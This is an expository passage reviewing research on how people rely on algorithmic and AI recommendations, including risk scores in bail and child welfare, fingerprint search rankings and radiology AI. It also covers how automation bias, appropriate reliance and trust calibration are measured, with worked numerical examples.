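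The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the system had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most of the resulting errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

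Staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before the tool existed, they investigated 58% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They were about as likely to investigate a report that deserved the mandatory label whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

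Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the system marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the reports it marked as mandatory. Inflated scores lower on the scale did not affect their decisions as clearly. Underestimates may have been easier to notice because, when a fault removed a family's history from the calculation, staff could still see that history in the files. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study that found a different pattern among Maryland judges who received mistaken sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept sentences that were too light and discount those that were too heavy.

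The corrected score is only the model's estimate, so agreement with it does not prove that staff were right, but later events support their judgment. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others.

The staff may never have suspected a fault. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records, and they only needed to keep giving this evidence some weight. They had also learned the work before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that people hired later would do as well. The tool showed its scores without explanation. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led staff to think they no longer needed to open the files.

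### When an override is justified

The bail and child-welfare studies are compatible, partly because they examined different things. Angelova and colleagues compared people's decisions with the algorithm's across all cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether people noticed a particular kind of error, so their study doesn't show whether staff made better decisions overall than a correctly working tool would have. The officials in the two studies also had different evidence about when their systems were wrong.

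The system in the earlier example is right in 80 cases out of 100, so the odds that its recommendation is right are 4 to 1. A fact about the case is a reason to doubt the recommendation only if the fact occurs more often when the system is wrong than when it is right. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one are equally harmful. If the fact occurs three times as often when the system is wrong, the odds fall to 4 to 3, and following the system is still better. If it occurs five times as often, the odds fall to 4 to 5, and overriding is better.

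A person's own contrary opinion is evidence of this kind, but it is often too weak to justify overriding the system. In the earlier example, the person was right in 70 cases working alone, but when she and the system disagreed, the system was right in 24 of 38 cases, so she needs a further reason to override it.

The hotline staff sometimes had good reason to reject a score. A very low score for a family whose file lists several earlier interventions is much more likely when the tool has lost the family's history than when it is working. By contrast, another defendant's violent crime is no more likely to be in the news when the algorithm is wrong about the person now in court. The news should therefore not change the judge's estimate of whether the algorithm is wrong, and a judge who detains someone because of it is rejecting good advice for no reason.

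Facts that the system has already counted are harder to assess. Defendants the judges detained against the algorithm's advice had more previous arrests and convictions than those they released in line with it. The score already included criminal history, so some judges may have counted it twice. But this algorithm was deliberately simple, and a judge could in principle weigh a criminal record better than it did.

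Officials have little chance to learn which of their reasons for overriding a risk score are good. A judge who releases a defendant against the recommendation may later hear that he missed his court date. If she detains him against the recommendation, she never finds out whether he would have appeared, so an unnecessary detention does not reduce her confidence in her own judgment.

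## How recommendations change the way experts read evidence

Hotline staff in Allegheny County could check a faulty risk score against the family's file and decide which to believe. That check works less well when a recommendation changes how a person reads the evidence, whether it is a file, an X-ray or a fingerprint.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A hospital system might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver a drug through an infusion pump. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a physician might choose the treatment herself after a machine makes the diagnosis.

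When a system misinterprets evidence, the error is especially hard to notice. For example, a shadow on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the system correctly attributes the shadow to pneumonia but recommends the wrong drug, the physician can see that the drug does not suit the diagnosis. But if it wrongly attributes the shadow to pneumonia and recommends antibiotics, the treatment fits the diagnosis and nothing looks wrong. Once the physician thinks she knows what the shadow is, she may not ask whether the patient has a cough, even though the absence of one would make cancer more likely.

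Experiments suggest that a breakdown harms performance most when the machine has been making the choice as well as analyzing the information. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which covered 18 experiments comparing more and less automated versions of a task. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and with worse performance after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). In the six studies that compared help with analysis to help with choosing, the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90, although the −0.90 appears to come from only two of them.

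These were complete breakdowns, so people had to take over. A wrong diagnosis does not alert them that they need to, so the −0.90 does not show that mistaken analysis is less dangerous. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable.

### Fingerprints in a ranked list

Police laboratories use automated systems to search for the source of a fingerprint left at a crime scene. The system lists the most similar prints in its database, with the highest score first. An examiner then compares each candidate with the crime-scene print and declares an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. The system therefore gathers the evidence and also partly analyzes it by ranking the candidates.

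Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the ranking affects the comparison. They sent 23 qualified examiners lists of 10 or 20 candidates for 160 marks of medium or low quality. The examiners believed the lists were ordinary casework. The researchers put the matching print at or near the top or bottom of the list, or left it out. Different examiners saw the same match in different positions, so differences between the prints could not explain the results. The examiners had to compare every candidate, which came to 55,200 comparisons.

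Examiners failed to identify the matching print in 502 of 1,832 cases (27.4%). They missed it 26% of the time when it was at the top of the list, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the bottom, with no statistically clear effect of position overall. But they spent longer on the match when it was at the top. They made more errors in quick comparisons, where they were also more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top. This difference was smaller in longer comparisons.

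False identifications were rare, with 49 in the experiment, but they clustered in the first two positions on the list. Dror and Wertheim thought 37 of them might be clerical errors, because the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, perhaps by clicking twice. The other 12 also clustered near the top. In a few cases, an examiner chose a wrong print high on the list although the true match was further down.

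Those few cases don't establish Dror and Wertheim's conclusion that position, rather than similarity, caused the errors. The system puts the most similar wrong prints near the top, so a convincing lookalike could mislead an examiner even with the true match lower down. A second experiment, which shuffled the candidates on some lists, found the same clustering. This partly answers the objection, but there were only 31 false identifications to analyse. Examiners in that experiment also missed more matches when the list was shuffled, but a third experiment did not repeat this result. Changing the displayed scores had no clear overall effect on missed matches in either experiment.

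An examiner has good reason to look longest at the top candidate, because an accurate system often ranks the true match first. But the ranking may also make her readier to see a match. If it does, a court that treats her conclusion as independent of the ranking will overestimate how much her agreement adds to the case against a suspect.

A large database also makes a close resemblance less informative. Suppose one person in ten million has a print similar enough to a mark to mislead an examiner. Comparing the mark with a single innocent suspect will almost never produce a false match, but searching 50 million prints should turn up about five such people, and the system will place them near the top of its list. Examiners therefore need to demand a closer resemblance from a candidate found by the search than from a suspect the police found by other means. Dror and Wertheim cite the mistaken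 identification in the Madrid bombing case, in which a search of tens of millions of prints found one remarkably similar to the mark.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Software for radiologists may mark a suspicious area or suggest a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) studied the effect of wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

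| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. But the table does not include their accuracy without suggestions. If a group would have rated 60% of cases correctly without help, part of the gap between its two accuracy figures is the benefit of correct suggestions.

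The radiologists also had some reason to trust the system, although they trusted it too much in the later cases. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, while 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. A system that is right 70% of the time has less than a 3% chance of starting with ten correct answers, so after those ten a sensible person would have expected it to be right more often than that.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar experiment, in which nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced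 readers. Each group made only 30 readings of these scans, presumably three readers with ten scans each, so the unchanged figure for the most experienced group may be due to chance.

These false findings drew attention to something harmless. A later eye-tracking study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham examined the opposite error, in which software leaves a cancer unmarked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.

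The readers also looked slightly less closely at those cases. They fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and held it on each point for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Changes of 4% to 6% seem too small to explain such a large fall in detection. Perhaps some readers looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, which would be more an error of interpretation than of attention.

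False marks did less harm in this study. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone, but only two did with the tool, despite its three false marks. However, every reader worked alone first. If readers became less willing to report a cancer in the second round, sensitivity would fall and specificity would rise whatever the tool did. The researchers also chose unusually hard cases, and the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so the figures do not predict how many cancers a screening service would miss.

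Radiologists in ordinary practice also seem to treat positive and negative results differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed a hospital tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and found that radiologists accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. This is sensible where the condition is uncommon, as the base-rate example showed.

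When radiologists overrode a negative result and diagnosed a clot, later scans supported them more often than when they rejected a positive one. This suggests that they overrode negatives for good reasons, but physicians choose which patients to scan again, and whoever reads the later scans may know the earlier diagnosis. Disagreement with the tool dropped sharply at first and then levelled off, which according to the study could reflect either learning or automation bias.

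Advice can also affect a radiologist's confidence without changing her diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any change. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. This effect would not show up in a score for correct ratings, but an overconfident resident may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

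### Two readings of the same X-ray

A radiologist and a classifier that examine the same image share much of their evidence, so their agreement should raise her confidence less than agreement between independent sources would. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured how radiologists deal with this overlap.

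The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. For each of two broad types of abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

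By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18.3% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did, reducing the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. The AI's predictions helped when they were confidently negative or when the radiologist was unsure, but did harm when the predictions were uncertain or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

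Distrust does not seem to explain the lack of improvement. The researchers had told the radiologists how well the algorithm performed and shown them 50 examples of its output. Only 16% of the radiologists said afterwards that the algorithm was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues instead modelled how the radiologists updated their beliefs. Leaving out random variation, the model is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(weight of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

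Logarithms turn the multiplication of odds, as in the earlier example of the physician and the infection, into addition. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and weighs the AI's prediction in light of what she has already seen. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the AI too little weight compared with her own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If *b* is larger, she gives the AI too much weight, which they call automation bias.

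Giving the AI too little weight can waste good advice, but it cannot make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI. Suppose a radiologist's own odds of disease are 1 to 5, and the AI's prediction should carry a weight of 9 to 1, making the correct odds 9 to 5, or 64%. If *b* is one half and *d* is 1, she uses the square root of the proper weight, 3 to 1, and reaches 3 to 5, or 38%, which moves her belief in the right direction but not far enough. If treatment is worthwhile above 50%, she wrongly withholds it, but she would have done the same without the AI.

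In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 3. On its own, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds of disease by 4. But the prediction depends mostly on the same shadow, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.2.

| How she uses the AI's prediction | Weight she gives it | Probability of disease |
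|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 to 1 | 40% |
| Allows for the overlap | 1.2 to 1 | 44% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 4 to 1 | 73% |
| Treats it as independent, with *b* equal to one half | 2 to 1 | 57% |

With a treatment threshold of 50%, she would correctly withhold treatment if she ignored the AI, but she wrongly gives it if she treats the AI's prediction as independent. This happens even when *b* is one half and she gives the prediction less weight than its accuracy seems to justify.

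She misjudges how much of the AI's prediction her own reading already covers. This is neither over-trust nor under-trust, and better information about the AI's accuracy would not correct it. She may already know exactly how accurate the AI is, since 4 to 1 is the right weight for its prediction alone. If a trainer persuaded her to give the AI full weight, she would move from 57% to 73%, further from the right answer. Giving the AI less than full weight partly offsets her mistake about the overlap, so correcting only one of the two errors can make her estimate less accurate.

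Neglecting overlap may also explain why uncertain predictions did harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI estimates a 40% chance for one of them. That estimate puts the patient's odds at six times the average patient's. A radiologist who has studied the same X-ray and thinks the chance is 5% would multiply her own odds by six, and go up to 24%, if she treated the prediction as new evidence. If most of it repeats what she has already seen, and the right multiplier is two, she should go up to only about 10%.

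Other evidence suggests that neither error is unique to radiologists. Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model of overlapping information. They base the model on experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people neglected the correlation between several sources. Participants in a study by Kovach and colleagues also gave an AI too little weight, but they appeared to give it more when they believed it was more accurate, so trust still matters even if it is only part of the problem.

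Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave AI too little weight on average across all of its predictions, while Dratsch and colleagues reported that mammogram readers followed many wrong suggestions. These findings are compatible because someone who generally gives an AI too little weight can still accept a misleading prediction, as the example of the faint shadow shows. The mammogram readers had also just seen ten correct suggestions.

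Experience gave some protection in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, but Yu and colleagues later reanalyzed the chest X-ray data and could not predict from radiologists' characteristics or unaided accuracy how AI would affect them. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its senior radiologists will combine the evidence well.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out which cases should go to a radiologist, to the AI, or to both together, given the cost of missed diagnoses and of radiologists' time. They found that most should go to one or the other alone. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would have gone to both. But the gain from perfect combination looks modest. On a scale of diagnostic accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own assessments scored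 0.88.

These estimates depend on the specialists' judgement, which may be wrong, although the main results held when the researchers defined the standard in other ways. The algorithm also dates from 2019. With a more accurate one, giving AI too little weight would do more harm, and the case for letting it decide alone could be stronger.

### Losing the skill to read without help

People who rely on a system for a long time may become worse at the task themselves. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it, and they listed loss of skill among the effects designers should weigh. Skills can decline even without over-trust, because a person who knows exactly how reliable a system is may still get too little practice.

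Loss of skill also changes how much reliance is appropriate. In the earlier example of 100 two-way choices, the system was right in 63% of its disagreements with the person. If lack of practice lowers her unaided score from 70 to 60, the system is right in 32 of 44 disagreements, or 73%. She then has more reason to follow it, and following it gives her still less practice. Her results may look fine as long as the system works. If it fails, she gets 60 cases right on her own, ten fewer than before her skill declined.

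Short experiments cannot measure how quickly experts lose skill. In most of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis, the participants were students with little established skill to lose, so when they did badly after a breakdown, it was more likely because they had lost track of what the system was doing. In the chest X-ray experiment, some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart. An AI prediction from an earlier session did not noticeably affect their later unaided readings of the same patient. This suggests that memory of individual cases had little effect, but four sessions are far too few to reveal a decline in skill.

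Trainees who use AI may never learn to read well alone. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, quoted by AuntMinnie, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna called for particular care in preparing residents and for research on how automation bias affects learning. Such research would have to test people without the AI, both before they start using it and after months of use. Without these tests, a fall in disagreement like the one among the pulmonary embolism readers could mean that they had learned to use the tool well, stopped checking it, or become less able to spot its mistakes.

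## From trust to reliance: how calibration is measured

To find out whether people's trust in a system is calibrated, a researcher needs to measure how much they trust or rely on it and how good it is, and needs a way to compare the two.

### What a trust questionnaire can show

Most trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about a system, often on a scale from 1 to 7. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers on efforts to calibrate trust and lists more than a dozen such questionnaires. Sixteen studies used the most common one, by Jian and colleagues, while some researchers asked a single question of their own.

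Suppose people who use a system that is right 80% of the time give it an average trust rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody can tell whether 5 is too high, because no point on the scale stands for 80% accuracy. Converting the rating to a fraction doesn't help. A 5 is two-thirds of the way from 1 to 7, but a person who ticks it isn't claiming that the system is right two-thirds of the time, and someone with the same expectations might tick 6.

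Researchers usually get round this by comparing groups. They count trust as calibrated if people with a reliable system report more of it than people with an unreliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this comparison is only relative. Users of a system that is 90% accurate might rate their trust at 6, and users of one that is 60% accurate might rate theirs at 5. The order is right, but the second group may still trust its system far too much.

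Other researchers correlate trust with reliability and treat a higher correlation as better calibration. But a correlation is not affected by the average level of trust or by how widely it varies, so it can be high even when trust is poorly calibrated. Of the two growers with the plant disease app, the first had expectations that varied too little across the three crops, and the second had expectations that were each 20 points too low. Both sets of expectations still have a correlation of 1 with the app's accuracy.

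A researcher can get a common scale by asking for a percentage, as Kovach and colleagues did when they asked participants how accurate the AI was. But the answer measures a belief about the system, not the attitude of trust.

Questionnaire answers also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Its correlation with how often they used the AI's explanations was weaker, at 0.26.

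### What agreement and switching miss

An advantage of measuring behaviour is that researchers can sometimes calculate the best behaviour. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles. Participants could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers used the aid's reliability to work out how many images a participant should hand over. Handing over 18, for instance, could then count as over-trust and handing over 10 as under-trust. But a participant may hand over too many images to save effort, rather than because they trust the aid too much.

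When a system gives separate recommendations, researchers often measure how frequently people's final answers agree with it (the agreement fraction) and how frequently people change their answers to match it (the switch fraction). *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses both, and counts switches only where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

Agreement can be high even when nobody relies on the system. In the earlier example of 100 two-way choices, the person and the system gave the same answer in 62 cases, so a person who never looked at the advice would still agree with it 62% of the time.

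The switch fraction avoids that problem but does not show whether people switched to the right answer. In the same example, a person who switched in exactly the 24 disagreements where the system was right would have a switch fraction of 63%. Someone who switched in 24 disagreements chosen at random would have the same switch fraction but get far fewer answers right.

### Judging twice

To separate good switches from bad ones, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. In the usual design, the person gives an answer, sees the system's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined two ratios for this design. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions case by case:

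- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which her final answer was right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which her final answer was still right.

Suppose a participant judges whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake. In 40 cases, her first answer is wrong and the advice is right. She switches in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 75%. In another 20 cases, her first answer is right and the advice is wrong. She keeps her answer in 12 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 60%.

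Each ratio is easy to maximise alone. Someone who always adopts the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never does scores the reverse. A person who switches at random in 75% of disagreements scores 75% and 25% on average. The two averages add up to 100% for any rate of random switching, so the participant's total of 135% is a sign that she can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

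In experiments, the ratios have moved in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance than feature-only explanations, but with lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

The ratios don't show whether a person would do better by always following the system, because that depends on how often its advice is right. The participant was right in 30 + 12 = 42 of the 60 disagreements, and would have been right in 40 if she had adopted all the advice. If the advice had been right in 50 of the 60, the same ratios would have given her 43.5 correct decisions on average, compared with 50 if she had adopted all of it.

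A ratio can also be calculated from very few cases. In the earlier example, the person was right and the system wrong in 14 cases out of 100, so an experiment with 20 trials would produce about three such cases per participant.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice may also change how they treat it. Dzindolet's experiments suggested that participants relied on an aid too much when they saw its answer before making their own decision and too little when they saw it afterwards, although the tasks differed in other ways. In ordinary use, many people see the recommendation before they form an opinion.

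### Three vocabularies for the same behaviour

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, 20 of which used a multi-step design. They sorted the definitions into three views. Ten studies took the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final answer. Ten used the view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which classifies the technology's influence as beneficial or detrimental. The table, adapted from their review, applies each view to the eight possible combinations.

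| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
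| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Correcting one's mistake after good advice is called appropriate reliance in one vocabulary and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The over-reliance rates also differ. Suppose that in the remaining 40 hotel reviews the participant's initial answer matches the AI's, correctly in 30 and wrongly in 10, and that she never changes her answer when they agree. The AI is then wrong in 30 cases in total, and her final answer matches its advice in 18 of them (the 8 where she switched to the AI's answer and the 10 where she had made the same mistake herself).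 The traditional over-reliance rate is therefore 60%. Counting only the cases where she was initially right gives 8 out of 20, or 40%. Even if she had ignored the AI completely, the traditional rate would be 33%, because it includes the 10 shared mistakes.

The overall rate of appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people accept right advice or reject wrong advice, has a different weakness. If the AI is usually right, the rate rises when people become more willing to accept any advice. Suppose the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a person accepts 80% of its right answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. Her rate is 72%. If she becomes 5 points more willing to accept any advice, the rate rises to 75%, although she is no better at spotting mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which adding explanations raised the overall rate by 2.1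 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice, without evidence that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on which measures to use. Thirteen of the 22 studies they reviewed reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so researchers were more likely to look for over-reliance. The participants were novices in 20 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

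### Separating two sources of loss

All of these measures treat following right advice as correct and following wrong advice as a mistake. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the ideal that people should follow a recommendation if and only if it is correct. But a person cannot know in advance which recommendations are correct, and sometimes the best decision is to follow one that turns out to be wrong.

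Guo and colleagues judge people by what they could have worked out from the available information. They also point to a contradiction in the usual approach. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers count individual errors, they often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on it too much.

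The framework replaces the single verdict with four scores. The baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and chooses between the two answers as well as that information allows. The person's actual score falls between the baseline and the benchmark, as does the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

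Suppose that the participant with the hotel reviews disagrees with the AI on 30 long reviews and 30 short ones. The AI is right on 28 of the long reviews and 12 of the short ones, so the participant is right on the other 18 short ones. If length is the only useful clue to who is right, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI on every long review and the participant on every short one, and gets 28 + 18 = 46 right.

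The participant followed the AI in 38 disagreements (30 rightly and 8 wrongly). If the ideal decision-maker also had to follow it 38 times, she would follow it on the 30 long reviews and 8 of the short ones. She would expect to get 28 + 8 × 0.4 + 22 × 0.6 = 44.4 right.

| Way of deciding | Correct in 60 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 40 |
| The participant | 42 |
| Ideal choice of cases, following the AI 38 times | 44.4 |
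| Ideal choice of cases, following it 30 times (benchmark) | 46 |

Combining the two sources could add at most 46 − 40 = 6 correct answers. Reliance loss, which comes from following the AI at the wrong rate, is (46 − 44.4)/6, or 27% of this possible gain. Discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, is (44.4 − 42)/6, or 40%. The participant achieved the remaining third. She over-relies on the AI, following it in 63% of disagreements when 50% would be best, but persuading her to follow it less often would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

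The ideal decision-maker scores below 100% on both of Schemmer's ratios. She accepts right advice in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%, and resists wrong advice in 18 of 20, or 90%. The participant scores 75% on the first ratio, higher than the ideal, because she also followed the AI on short reviews, where it was usually wrong.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people also tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. An ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' opinions, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

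The benchmark is hard to estimate when almost every case is different, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the recorded outcomes as if they were the true probabilities. This gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight, which raises the benchmark and can exaggerate discrimination loss. As a check, they also grouped similar cases, which tends to make the benchmark too low, and they report that their conclusions held. This matters for their finding, described earlier, that participants in the law-school test experiment lost most by following the AI on the wrong questions.

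### Whether participants knew what to aim for

A benchmark also needs a scoring rule that participants know. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person with the same information could have worked out the best one. Researchers must therefore tell participants the available actions, the scoring rule, and enough about how the evidence relates to the truth to work out the best decision.

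In one of their examples, a person sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of trouble, and getting wet is 5. Leaving the umbrella at home means an expected 1.5 units of trouble, which is more than the 1 unit from carrying it, so she should take it. If the day stays dry, a researcher who judges her decision by whether it rained will record an error, although she decided correctly.

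A similar problem arises when a study doesn't tell participants how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. If a participant thinks that calling an honest review fake is three times as bad as missing a fake one, then by the earlier rule for unequal harms she is right to reject a verdict of "fake" that is only 67% likely to be correct. A researcher who counts both mistakes equally will call her choice under-reliance.

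Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, but only ten of those (26%) gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. Participants in the other 29 may still have decided badly, but those experiments cannot distinguish poor judgement from a reasonable guess about an unstated goal.

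### Tracking the gap during use

All of these measures come after the event, when researchers know the right answers. Some engineers want a system to detect miscalibration while someone is using it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that continually estimates the user's trust, *H*, and its own trustworthiness, *M*, both between 0 and 1. It then calculates the gap

Δ = *H* − *M*

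The chatbot classifies the user as over-trusting if Δ is above a threshold, under-trusting if Δ is below the negative of that threshold, and calibrated otherwise. The designers set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

The formula works only if the same number means the same thing for *H* and *M*. In the prototype, the first value of *H* came from a questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 7 converted to fractions (a 5 became 0.67). It averaged 0.658 across participants. The first value of *M* was 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general test of knowledge. All 15 participants therefore began in "under-trust" before using the chatbot, although they had reported a fairly strong intention to trust it.

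Later values had problems too. About 85% of the new evidence in *H* came from whether the user accepted the chatbot's answer, so *H* measured reliance more than attitude. An observer secretly introduced flaws into some answers and corrected others, and also entered the judgements that changed *M*. The observer entered these judgements before the user saw the answer, so each flaw lowered *M* one step before *H* could change. In one session this produced a gap of +0.384, the session's largest, before the user could notice the flaw.

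Over 144 steps, the chatbot would have classed users as miscalibrated 103 times. The designers had set the strictest threshold for legal tasks because errors there seemed riskiest, but those tasks crossed their threshold least often, since their gaps were smaller. Ding and colleagues report these faults and conclude that a single difference between two numbers loses too much information, because it does not show which number is wrong.

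Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid the common scale by measuring only results. They define miscalibration as the reward a team would have earned by making the best decision every time, minus the reward it actually earned. To reduce this loss, they use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that uses the details of each case to choose an option and learns from the resulting reward. The algorithm predicts the best answer, and an indicator marks a person's or machine's opinion as one to trust if it matches that prediction.

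They tested the idea on records from three earlier experiments. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from 504 videos, first alone and then with an AI's opinion. Based on the reward totals, the endoscopists were right in 80% of diagnoses alone and 85% with advice, while the AI was right in 87%. The best version of the bandit reached 96%.

That result may overstate the algorithm's performance. The 8,619 diagnoses covered only 504 lesions, so the algorithm had usually received feedback on the same lesion before, which would not happen with new patients. Performance also depended heavily on the version of the algorithm. The version that did best on the endoscopy data did worse than people with AI advice on one set of defendants' records, and the version that did best on those records did worse than the endoscopists on the endoscopy data.

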